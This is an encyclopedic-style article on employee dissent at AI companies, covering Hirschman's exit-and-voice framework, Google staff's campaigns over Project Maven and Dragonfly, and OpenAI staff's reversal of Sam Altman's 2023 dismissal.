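# Employee dissent inside AI companies: when staff objections change what a company does

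## What staff can do when they object, and what counts as binding change

Employee dissent is objection by staff to a decision of their own company, from a private message to a manager to a mass resignation. The practice is older than the AI industry. Two Polaroid employees launched the first anti-apartheid boycott of an American corporation, as Abdalla (2025) recounts in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*. Dissent at AI companies became public in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. Staff at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other firms have since objected to military and immigration-enforcement customers, a censored search engine, the dismissal of a chief executive and an executive's political donations. Some of those objections ended a contract or changed its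 terms, while others had no effect visible from outside the company.

### Who decides

In most companies, the chief executive and the managers below sign customer contracts, and the largest or most sensitive deals may go to the board of directors, which answers to the shareholders. The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, an international standard, make the board responsible for setting strategy and risk policy, monitoring management and choosing key executives, according to the summary in *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025). *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns companies that adopt AI, treats the decision whether to deploy it as part of the board's strategy role, even if the firm has a prominent technology chief or ethics committee. It also notes that the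 literature has paid little attention to the position of employees when boards make these decisions.

Some AI companies have an additional body that can, at least on paper, overrule managers for reasons other than profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board kept control when OpenAI set up a commercial arm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a trust with the power to elect directors. Staff do not choose the members of these bodies. German law gives employees of large companies seats on the supervisory board, but American law has no such rule, and the best-known disputes have taken place at American companies. An engineer at one of them who objects to a customer has no vote on the contract and may never see its text.

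### The forms dissent takes

Most objections start as a conversation. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people, most of them working software engineers, about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. One machine-learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would end up in surveillance. He told managers that the team was too short of staff for that problem, and steered the project towards the narrower task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. In another case, a manager wanted an app to track workers' locations, and an engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever a worker left the site. The manager shared the concern about privacy but rejected the proposal because it was too much work.

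Staff can object together by signing a petition or open letter, which shows how many of them agree. In 2018, Google employees wrote an open letter against Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020).

Work refusal means staying in the job but declining a particular piece of work. A developer of hospital software refused to help rush out an update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Refusal can also be quieter. Some engineers in a study by Widder and colleagues asked for another assignment, and one worked at a company whose policy let anyone decline military projects. A reassigned engineer described the limits of the tactic: "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

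Staff can take a dispute outside the company by leaking documents or speaking publicly. Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook, disclosed the company's own research showing that its platform amplified hate and misinformation. Staff can also resign publicly, as the scientist Jack Poulson did when he left Google over Dragonfly, citing a "forfeiture of our values".

Union action is rarer, since few technology workers belong to unions. The closest large example is the Google walkout of November 2018, a one-day strike by 20,000 employees and contractors over sexual harassment. Belfield credits it with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their disputes out of court. Only one of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed mentioned collective bargaining, and he had tried to organise a union alone.

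Staff can also appeal to courts or government. Workers whom Microsoft had wrongly classed as contractors won a class action against the company in the late 1990s. One engineer had a client who wanted a system that he expected to break the law. He asked for every requirements document he could get, planning to take them to the FBI, but never did.

Staff often use these forms of objection in sequence. In the dispute over Google's drone-video work, workers leaked information to the media and signed the open letter after the press reports appeared, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

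### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two ways of responding to a firm, organisation or country that has disappointed its customers or members. Exit is leaving, and voice is trying to change things from inside by argument, petition or protest. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person slower to leave and more willing to argue. Work refusal does not fit neatly into exit or voice, because the person stays but withholds labour, as someone who resigns would.

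Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have a reason to listen to staff who they believe might leave. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues similarly said that ultimatums work when management thinks it may lose "a big chunk of employees". But Hirschman also argued that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members actually leave. In one of his examples, the parents who care most about quality move their children out of a declining public school, which then loses the people most likely to press it to improve.

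Suppose that twenty engineers in a division of two hundred object to a contract, and the five most senior resign over it. The resignations hurt the company, perhaps badly, but only once, and the fifteen remaining objectors lose their best-placed advocates. Several of the people Widder and colleagues studied regretted resigning, since the company simply hired a replacement and carried on. There were exceptions, including a contractor who heard that the client had cancelled the project after he quit. Departures can also strengthen protest among those who stay, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration helped to bring the remaining population out onto the streets.

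Voice also gives a company more information than exit does. Hirschman (1974), in a later essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, contrasted the detail of voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". An employee who leaves without giving reasons tells the company only that someone left. Hirschman also predicted that customers would go elsewhere if a firm's food started to taste worse, but complain if it became a health hazard. Investors similarly usually sold their shares in companies they disliked, but tried to influence management over pollution or racial discrimination. This may help to explain why engineers who would quietly change jobs over pay will write open letters about drones.

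The same essay helps explain the timing of protests. If a company drops a contract, everyone who disliked it benefits, including those who never signed the petition, so each person is tempted to stay quiet and let someone else take the risk. Employees who seem apathetic may care strongly but hope that others will act. Yet people can sometimes come to find taking part rewarding in itself, and then participation jumps. On this account, a workforce can look indifferent for months and then produce thousands of signatures in a week.

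Hirschman's model fits customers better than employees. A shopper who complains risks very little, whereas an employee complains to the people who set her pay and can dismiss her. They may see the complaint as disloyal, in which case a loyal employee keeps quiet, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. The model also has no obvious place for the engineer who was told to build a tool for evading spam filters and deliberately built a poor one. Later writers added the category "neglect" for this. Managers cannot concede anything to this kind of objection because the employee makes no demand.

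### When a change is binding

Two of the Google employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter were already tired of fighting project by project. In an email that Belfield quotes, they wrote that staff organising against the latest project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions", and called the approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They wanted something that would hold without a new campaign each time. A binding change is a change of that kind, and it has to pass three tests:

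1. Conduct. The company does something different from what it did before, or would have done. A statement of principles or a promise to review the matter is not enough.
2. Enforcement. Someone other than the managers who made the change can compel the company to keep to it. That could be a court, a regulator, or a board or trust with independent power.
3. Duration. The change survives once the press has moved on, the organisers have left and the next contract is up for signature.

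The tests can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. A company sells a city police force software that reads number plates, and the contract includes a face-matching feature. Three hundred employees sign a petition against the feature. The chief executive promises at a staff meeting to switch it off, and engineers do so a week later. Officers can no longer use the feature, so the decision passes the test of conduct.

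The decision fails on enforcement. The contract still lists face matching among the services for sale, so the only outsider with a legal claim is the police force, and its claim is to get the feature back. The employees are not parties to the contract, and no regulator ordered the change. The decision also fails on duration. A year later, two of the organisers have left, the police are asking why they pay for something they do not receive, and a new head of sales turns face matching back on.

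An amended contract would have been somewhat better. If both sides had signed a clause forbidding face matching, the police could no longer have demanded it. But only the company, in practice its managers, could have enforced the clause against the police, and the two sides could have agreed to delete it at any time. Full enforcement would require a third party with rights of its own, such as a court applying a statute or an auditor who can inspect the system's logs and publish the findings.

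A change that nobody can enforce may still last for years because reversing it would be embarrassing or expensive. The enforcement test identifies what protects a change, but it doesn't reliably predict whether managers will reverse it. Any judgment about how long changes from recent disputes will last is provisional. Outside enforcement can also work against staff. Abdalla reports that companies have started to accept contract clauses that bar them from cancelling under pressure from workers.

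### Five questions for any case

Disputes are easier to compare when the same facts are on the table for each:

- What did staff demand?
- What could they withhold?
- What changed?
- Who can enforce the change?
- How long did it last?

The scope of a demand matters because a company can grant a narrow one, such as dropping a single contract, without meeting a broader one, such as ending all military work. Scope also affects the odds of success. Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by whether they called into question a bug, a feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing, and found the broader concerns harder to resolve. An engineer who reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes got a prompt investigation, while one at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the firm.

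Staff have leverage to the extent that they can credibly threaten to harm the company if it goes ahead with something they oppose. That leverage comes from what they can withhold, which may be their labour, scarce expertise or continued presence.

### Why the famous cases mislead

The crane fault and the hospital update were successes that never made the news, and failures go unreported just as easily. One engineer objected to a rounding rule for map coordinates that would have wrongly denied some property owners insurance, and suggested flagging borderline addresses for a further check. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. These cases are known only because researchers asked about them. Widder and colleagues caution that their participants chose to take part, so the study cannot show how common such cases are.

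Newspapers give a different picture, biased towards actions that become public. Abdalla searched American papers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and, from an initial 11,859 articles, found 154 relevant ones describing 153 actions. Anonymous leaks to the media made up 22%, petitions and similar internal protests another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Leaks go directly to reporters and lawsuits leave a public record, while a talk with a manager leaves none. The count falls after 2020, and Abdalla acknowledges that the data cannot show whether staff protested less or editors lost interest. Non-disclosure agreements hide more dissent, in some cases even after people have left. Research can add further bias. Boag et al. (2022) analysed a public archive of collective action by technology workers and chose three successful campaigns as illustrations, which help explain how campaigns win but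 give little indication of how often they do.

Most unease probably never becomes dissent. In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, reported in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. The question was hypothetical, and developers may act differently when actually asked. AI staff may be more willing to leave than other technology workers. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

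Disputes that never become public can bias the record either way, since missing failures make dissent look more effective than it is and missing successes make it look less effective. Disputes often become public only after private argument has failed, so the known cases over-represent stubborn managements and contracts that a company badly wants. A success rate calculated from these cases would mean very little, though each case can still show how a particular objection succeeded or failed.

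## Google drops Project Maven, 2018

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 as a pilot programme to analyse video collected by its drones. Software goes through the footage and classifies objects such as houses and cars, Gizmodo reporter Kate Conger explained in an interview with WNYC Studios. Google supplied AI software for this work. Much of the argument that followed was about how directly this labelling contributes to killing. Some drones rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people as missile targets, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018).

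Google signed the contract around September 2017 and told few employees. Most staff outside the cloud division did not know about it until February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Gizmodo made the contract public in March.

### Nine engineers and the air gap

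Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap. Commercial cloud providers typically keep data from several companies on one server. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the others on the network, so an agency knows which machine holds its data and can wipe it. Specialists disagree about how much security this adds, but government agencies like it.

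Google needed the air gap to compete for government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had each built a separate government cloud and held "High" certificates under FedRAMP, the federal compliance standards for computing services, which let them sell to customers such as the Central Intelligence Agency. Google had only reached "Moderate". Without an air gap, it would struggle to win parts of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The engineers' refusal to build it was therefore holding up a whole class of contracts, including some that Google had not yet bid for.

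One of Bloomberg News's anonymous sources recalled that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the engineers had reduced its scope. Colleagues began calling them the "Group of Nine". Current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests over Maven.

It is less clear how much leverage the nine would have had if management had pressed them. The feature was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. Hölzle may also have been unusually receptive. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had assisted government surveillance, and a former executive who was present said that Hölzle supported them. The nine's refusal probably slowed Google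 down and made opposition respectable among other staff, but in 2026 the company agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks.

### The letter and its signatures

The protest letter, addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They warned that continued involvement would "irreparably damage" the company's image (The Washington Times, 2018).

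Counts of the signatures vary from about 3,000 to 4,000, mostly because they describe different dates. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that more than 3,100 people had signed by 4 April 2018, including dozens of senior engineers. By mid-May the number was almost 4,000, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon AI contract* (De Maesschalck, 2018). The Bend Bulletin gave about 4,000 at the start of June, and Bloomberg News gave more than 4,000 on 21 June, or roughly 5% of full-time staff. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) is dated 4 April, but its figure doesn't fit the newspaper count for that day, most likely because someone wrote the headline later.

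### Management's defence

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a companywide meeting. Google called its work on Maven "non-offensive", and a spokesman said that most people had signed the protest letter before the company had a chance to explain, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But the letter gained several hundred more signatures by the middle of May, after staff had heard the explanation, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the protest.

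Google's software was "non-offensive" in the sense that it labelled images and did not fire weapons. But the objectors cared about what the military would do with the labels. Many of the company's leading AI researchers worried that the contract was a first step towards using the technology for lethal purposes, and assurances about the current software could not resolve their concern about future contracts.

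Greene also told staff the deal was worth only $9 million. An internal email put it at a possible $15 million over 18 months, and in September 2017 a Google official in Washington had told colleagues she expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year. On 8 June 2018 Greene wrote to staff that she "did not always have accurate information" about Maven and that the $9 million figure was wrong. She regretted not correcting it sooner, but said managers had feared the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

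These figures help explain why Google could afford to give way. Its revenue in 2017 was $110 billion, so even $15 million was only about 0.014% of a year's sales. Google risked losing the later business, but company officials worried that the protests themselves would hurt its chances of getting it.

### Resignations and retreat

Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that by 14 May about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. One, Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined Google in 2011, had already left in April. He complained that Google had communicated poorly about the contract and about how the military was using its software. He said managers seemed surprised by how staff reacted. More than 90 academics also published an open letter urging Google to end the work, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

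The dozen resignations mattered mainly as a warning that people who were harder to replace might also leave. They would not by themselves have slowed a company with more than 80,000 employees. Belfield attributes much of the AI community's success in this period to how scarce its skills were, and cites a newspaper report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, advising AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

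On Friday 1 June, Greene told employees at a weekly meeting that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (The Next Web, 2018), citing Gizmodo, reports that she gave the backlash as the reason. Her explanation reached the press second-hand, but it is unusually direct evidence that dissent changed a decision, because companies that drop a contract under pressure can usually give a commercial reason instead. The staff letter had called for cancellation, but Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out.

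### The AI Principles

The second demand, for a policy, produced the AI Principles, which Google published on 7 June. The company set out seven objectives for its AI work and then, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", listed four exclusions:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating their injury
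- surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways that break internationally accepted norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law

The first exclusion let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The company also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

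This was much narrower than a promise never to build "warfare technology", and it might not have ruled out Maven. A manager who considered the project non-offensive could argue that the software's principal purpose was to sort images, and an objector could reply that sorting images for drone strikes directly facilitates injury. Both readings are reasonable, and Google's managers would have chosen between them.

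### The JEDI withdrawal

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, which had become the next target of protest. Fortune (2021) wrote that thousands of employees had "successfully lobbied to kill" the plan. The case for crediting staff is weaker than with Maven, because Google lacked the certificates that Amazon and Microsoft held and might have lost much of the contract anyway. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap may have contributed to that shortfall. If so, they did more to keep Google out of JEDI than the thousands who signed the Maven letter.

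Google's abstention lasted about three years. By November 2021 it was seeking part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a similar Pentagon contract. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that in 2018 Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by a well-organised group that was smaller than the number of military veterans and their families at the company. He implied they would be better prepared next time. The damage to Google's standing at the Pentagon was harder to judge, though Belfield thought in 2020 that the protests had "perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the military and technology firms.

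### Dragonfly and the privacy reviewers

The public dispute over Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, began in August 2018, two months after the company published its principles. Executives had discussed the plan since 2016, and engineers began building a prototype in early 2017. The search engine would have blacklisted thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", and linked people's searches to their mobile phone numbers. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 workers knew about it, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018).

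Google required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, took on the Dragonfly privacy review in January 2017. He and his colleagues concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese state's policing and surveillance system, with little or no legal ability to resist government requests. Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted a "pro forma" review. Beaumont reportedly said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," when he heard what the reviewers planned to ask.

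Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other leaders. They repeatedly postponed the meeting, then held it in late June 2017 without notifying him or the security team. Some engineers learned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. Zunger had already accepted a job elsewhere, but said he would otherwise probably have resigned in protest. Three others who had worked on Dragonfly, all still at Google and speaking anonymously, supported his account. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment, and Google declined to answer questions.

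After the press revealed Google's Chinese search engine project, as many as 1,400 employees signed a letter of complaint. They said they lacked the information needed "to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work, according to *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018). Human rights groups condemned the plan, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it.

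The decisive objection reportedly came from inside Google and concerned a skipped privacy review, a much smaller matter than censorship. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to the search company Baidu. Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these queries and used them to see which results people in China would want and which ones the government's firewall would block. From this they compiled a list of thousands of banned websites. Google required its privacy staff to review any such analysis of people's searches, but nobody had told them about this one, and they learned of it from a news report.

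They confronted the executives in charge, and Google told the engineers to stop using the data, according to two sources in The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018). The engineers switched to queries from Chinese speakers in countries such as Malaysia and the United States, but these differed too much from searches in mainland China to give accurate results. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other projects. BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated" …* reported that Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a Senate committee in July 2019, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly". The company said this was nothing new.

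The reviewers had leverage that the Maven signatories lacked because a company rule required their approval. They could object to a specific breach without having to persuade executives that censorship was wrong. But the rule had given Zunger almost no power in 2017, when executives could bypass the review without anyone outside the project noticing. The rule started to work after journalists exposed the plan and the breach became embarrassing.

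The privacy team's objections were only one reason the project stalled. Google also needed approval from Beijing, and employees had heard that the trade war between the United States and China was the main barrier to launch. Other sources thought the leaks and the wider backlash had forced executives to shelve the project, at least temporarily. Google never confirmed the story about the 265.com data.

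### How binding the changes were

The Maven decision passes the test of conduct because Google let the contract lapse even though officials expected it to grow. It fails on enforcement because no court or regulator ordered Google to leave, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it from signing a new military contract the next day. The result on duration is mixed. Not renewing ended Google's obligations under the contract, but the company's accompanying reluctance to take military work was fading by 2021.

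Dragonfly had much the same outcome. Google stopped the work, and the statement to the Senate made it more embarrassing to revive the project quietly. But in December 2018 Pichai had told Congress only that Google had no plans to launch "right now", and he declined to rule out a future launch.

The AI Principles came closest to what the Dragonfly organisers had asked for, a rule that would apply without a new campaign for every project. But Google wrote and interpreted the principles and could change them, and the original text announced a "willingness to adapt our approach". The list of excluded applications lasted six years and eight months, until Google removed the whole passage in February 2025, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported the removal based on screenshots of the old page.

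Hassabis, by then in charge of Google's AI research, and James Manyika, another senior executive, gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post of 4 February. They wrote that AI had changed from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could now follow. They also wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They said democracies should lead, and like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security.

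Only the last of these reasons bears directly on weapons. A technology with more users and more published standards could still have a list of forbidden uses, and the 2018 text had already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom work for a customer. Competition is a real reason to work with the military, and many people outside Google agree. But the post did not mention weapons or surveillance, so it did not explain why Google removed these particular pledges.

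Google replaced the exclusions with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Managers would now judge, contract by contract, work that the exclusions had ruled out. Fifteen days later, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) wrote to Pichai with questions about the change and noted that current and former employees were concerned. Markey could ask for written answers but had no power to restore the passage. Google (2026) still describes the revised principles as the guide to its work.

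### Fewer places to organise

Employees had learned about Maven from one another on company message boards and mailing lists. Google later restricted several of these channels, a lesson it took from the dispute, according to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven. She told Beatrice Nolan (no relation), the reporter of *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that the company "very much started to crack down on internal communication", closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Google did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

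In its own documents, Google confirms some tightening but gives a different motive. Its August 2019 community guidelines told staff that "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" disrupted the working day (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). They also warned employees against criticising projects without "good information", Business Insider reported in *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics*. This second rule bears directly on cases like Maven and Dragonfly, where staff began to object while the company was still keeping the details secret.

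Management did have other reasons to act. Fortune's *Inside Google's Civil War* describes harassment and trolling of workers on internal platforms, so Google might have wanted stricter rules even without Maven. It also could not ban all discussion. A 2019 settlement with the US labour board required Google to post a list of employee rights at its headquarters, including the right to discuss workplace conditions, according to Newsio's *Google curbs politics discussion among employees on U.S. Election Day* (2024). The case arose from a complaint by an employee who said Google had fired him for expressing conservative views, a claim the company disputed.

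Google tightened the restrictions in 2024, during protests over Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In March the company briefly shut an internal message board after employees posted comments about the contract. In April it fired 28 people over sit-ins, and its head of security warned anyone thinking of breaking company policy to "think again", Fortune (2024) reported. In September Google widened the ban on political discussion on Memegen, an internal board where staff post jokes and complaints, and said it would remove anyone who broke the rules three times. In 2026, employees petitioning against Google's contracts with US immigration enforcement said the company was censoring their internal posts too, according to *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*. They put the full petition on a public website, where managers could not take it down.

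## OpenAI staff reverse the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday, it agreed to take him back after nearly every employee had threatened to leave. The Google staff who opposed Maven had campaigned for months and won a partial concession. OpenAI's staff got most of what they asked for within two days of sending their letter, but they were opposing the board, and most of management supported the staff.

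### The board's power and its reason

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all subjects, benefits humanity. The independent directors held no equity. The board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could remove any director without notice, and Sutskever and the three outsiders formed that majority. They did not need consent from staff or from Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion but had no board seat.

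OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples, but some emerged later. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. GeekWire reported from court records that Toner and McCauley also testified they had found out about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

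### From dismissal to return

On Thursday night, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news at noon on Friday. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Executives said they would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes.

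Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, messaged Altman on Saturday morning. By that evening the company's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could support Altman "in whatever way is needed". On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The board stood by its decision and replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. Microsoft also committed to hiring any OpenAI employees who chose to join them.

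The staff letter began circulating on Monday. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," the signatories told the directors, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They also wanted two new independent directors. According to Mobile World Live, their choices were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and former OpenAI director.

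About 500 of roughly 770 employees (65%) signed the letter at the outset, and the total passed 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day it was 747 (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other published totals range from "at least 725" to "more than 750". The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Even if a few dozen were false, most of the company would still have supported the letter.

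Altman returned as chief executive under a board of three: Taylor as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Staff fell slightly short of their demands because D'Angelo had refused to resign and Hurd did not join the board.

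The staff also had little to do with choosing the replacement directors. Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives on the Tuesday. One executive answered a suggestion with "Strong strong no", and GeekWire later identified the rejected candidate as Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven dispute. Nadella denied at a trial in 2026 that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. The messages nevertheless show that Microsoft had a good deal of influence over who would oversee OpenAI.

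### Why the threat was credible

The directors initially meant to find out whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times. If even half the signatories had left, the board would have controlled a company that could barely operate. OpenAI could not have replaced several hundred specialists in a week, and its customers were already approaching its competitors Anthropic and Cohere in case the crisis continued.

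Managers can often discount threats to resign because leaving usually means giving up a salary and searching for a new job. Microsoft had largely removed these obstacles by offering every OpenAI employee a job. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the "blanket job guarantee" from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had forced the board to act.

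Staff had threatened to leave "imminently", so the directors had days to decide and could not wait for tempers to cool. Google's managers had more time because the contract in dispute there had a year left to run.

Some employees later said they had never wanted to go. "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," a former employee told Business Insider, as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for lost equity. But Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team, including matching unvested equity, at roughly $25 billion, nearly twice its pledged investment in OpenAI. This was only an estimate, not an offer, and nobody can know how many people would have moved. Still, the board would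 have taken an enormous risk by assuming that staff were bluffing.

### Shares and social pressure

Employees also had a pending deal to sell some of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with other buyers, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, and the money had not yet arrived. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm, which she did not name, had helped draft the staff letter. Thrive, the main buyer of the employees' shares, was leading other investors in trying to bring Altman back, which the employees also wanted.

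*Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of Business Insider's reporting, puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

The share sale is well documented, but the evidence that it motivated people to sign comes from a few anonymous interviews, which show that some signatories were thinking about money but not how many. The financial incentive would also have grown as the letter spread. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed risked holding shares in a company that had lost most of its staff, so even employees who agreed with the board had a reason to sign.

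There is less evidence of social pressure. Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pushed to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who refused, later said that there had been pressure, although he agreed that the directors should resign. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision, but the fear is plausible because 97% of the company asked for Altman's return, and the remaining 3% would have been easy to identify once he was back. Others may have kept quiet afterwards because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time gave departing staff a financial reason not to criticise the company.

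### What the inquiry and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check what the investigators examined or how they weighed it.

Much more became public in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI business, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His claims concerned the company's nonprofit status, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

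Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed the conflict partly to "misunderstandings".

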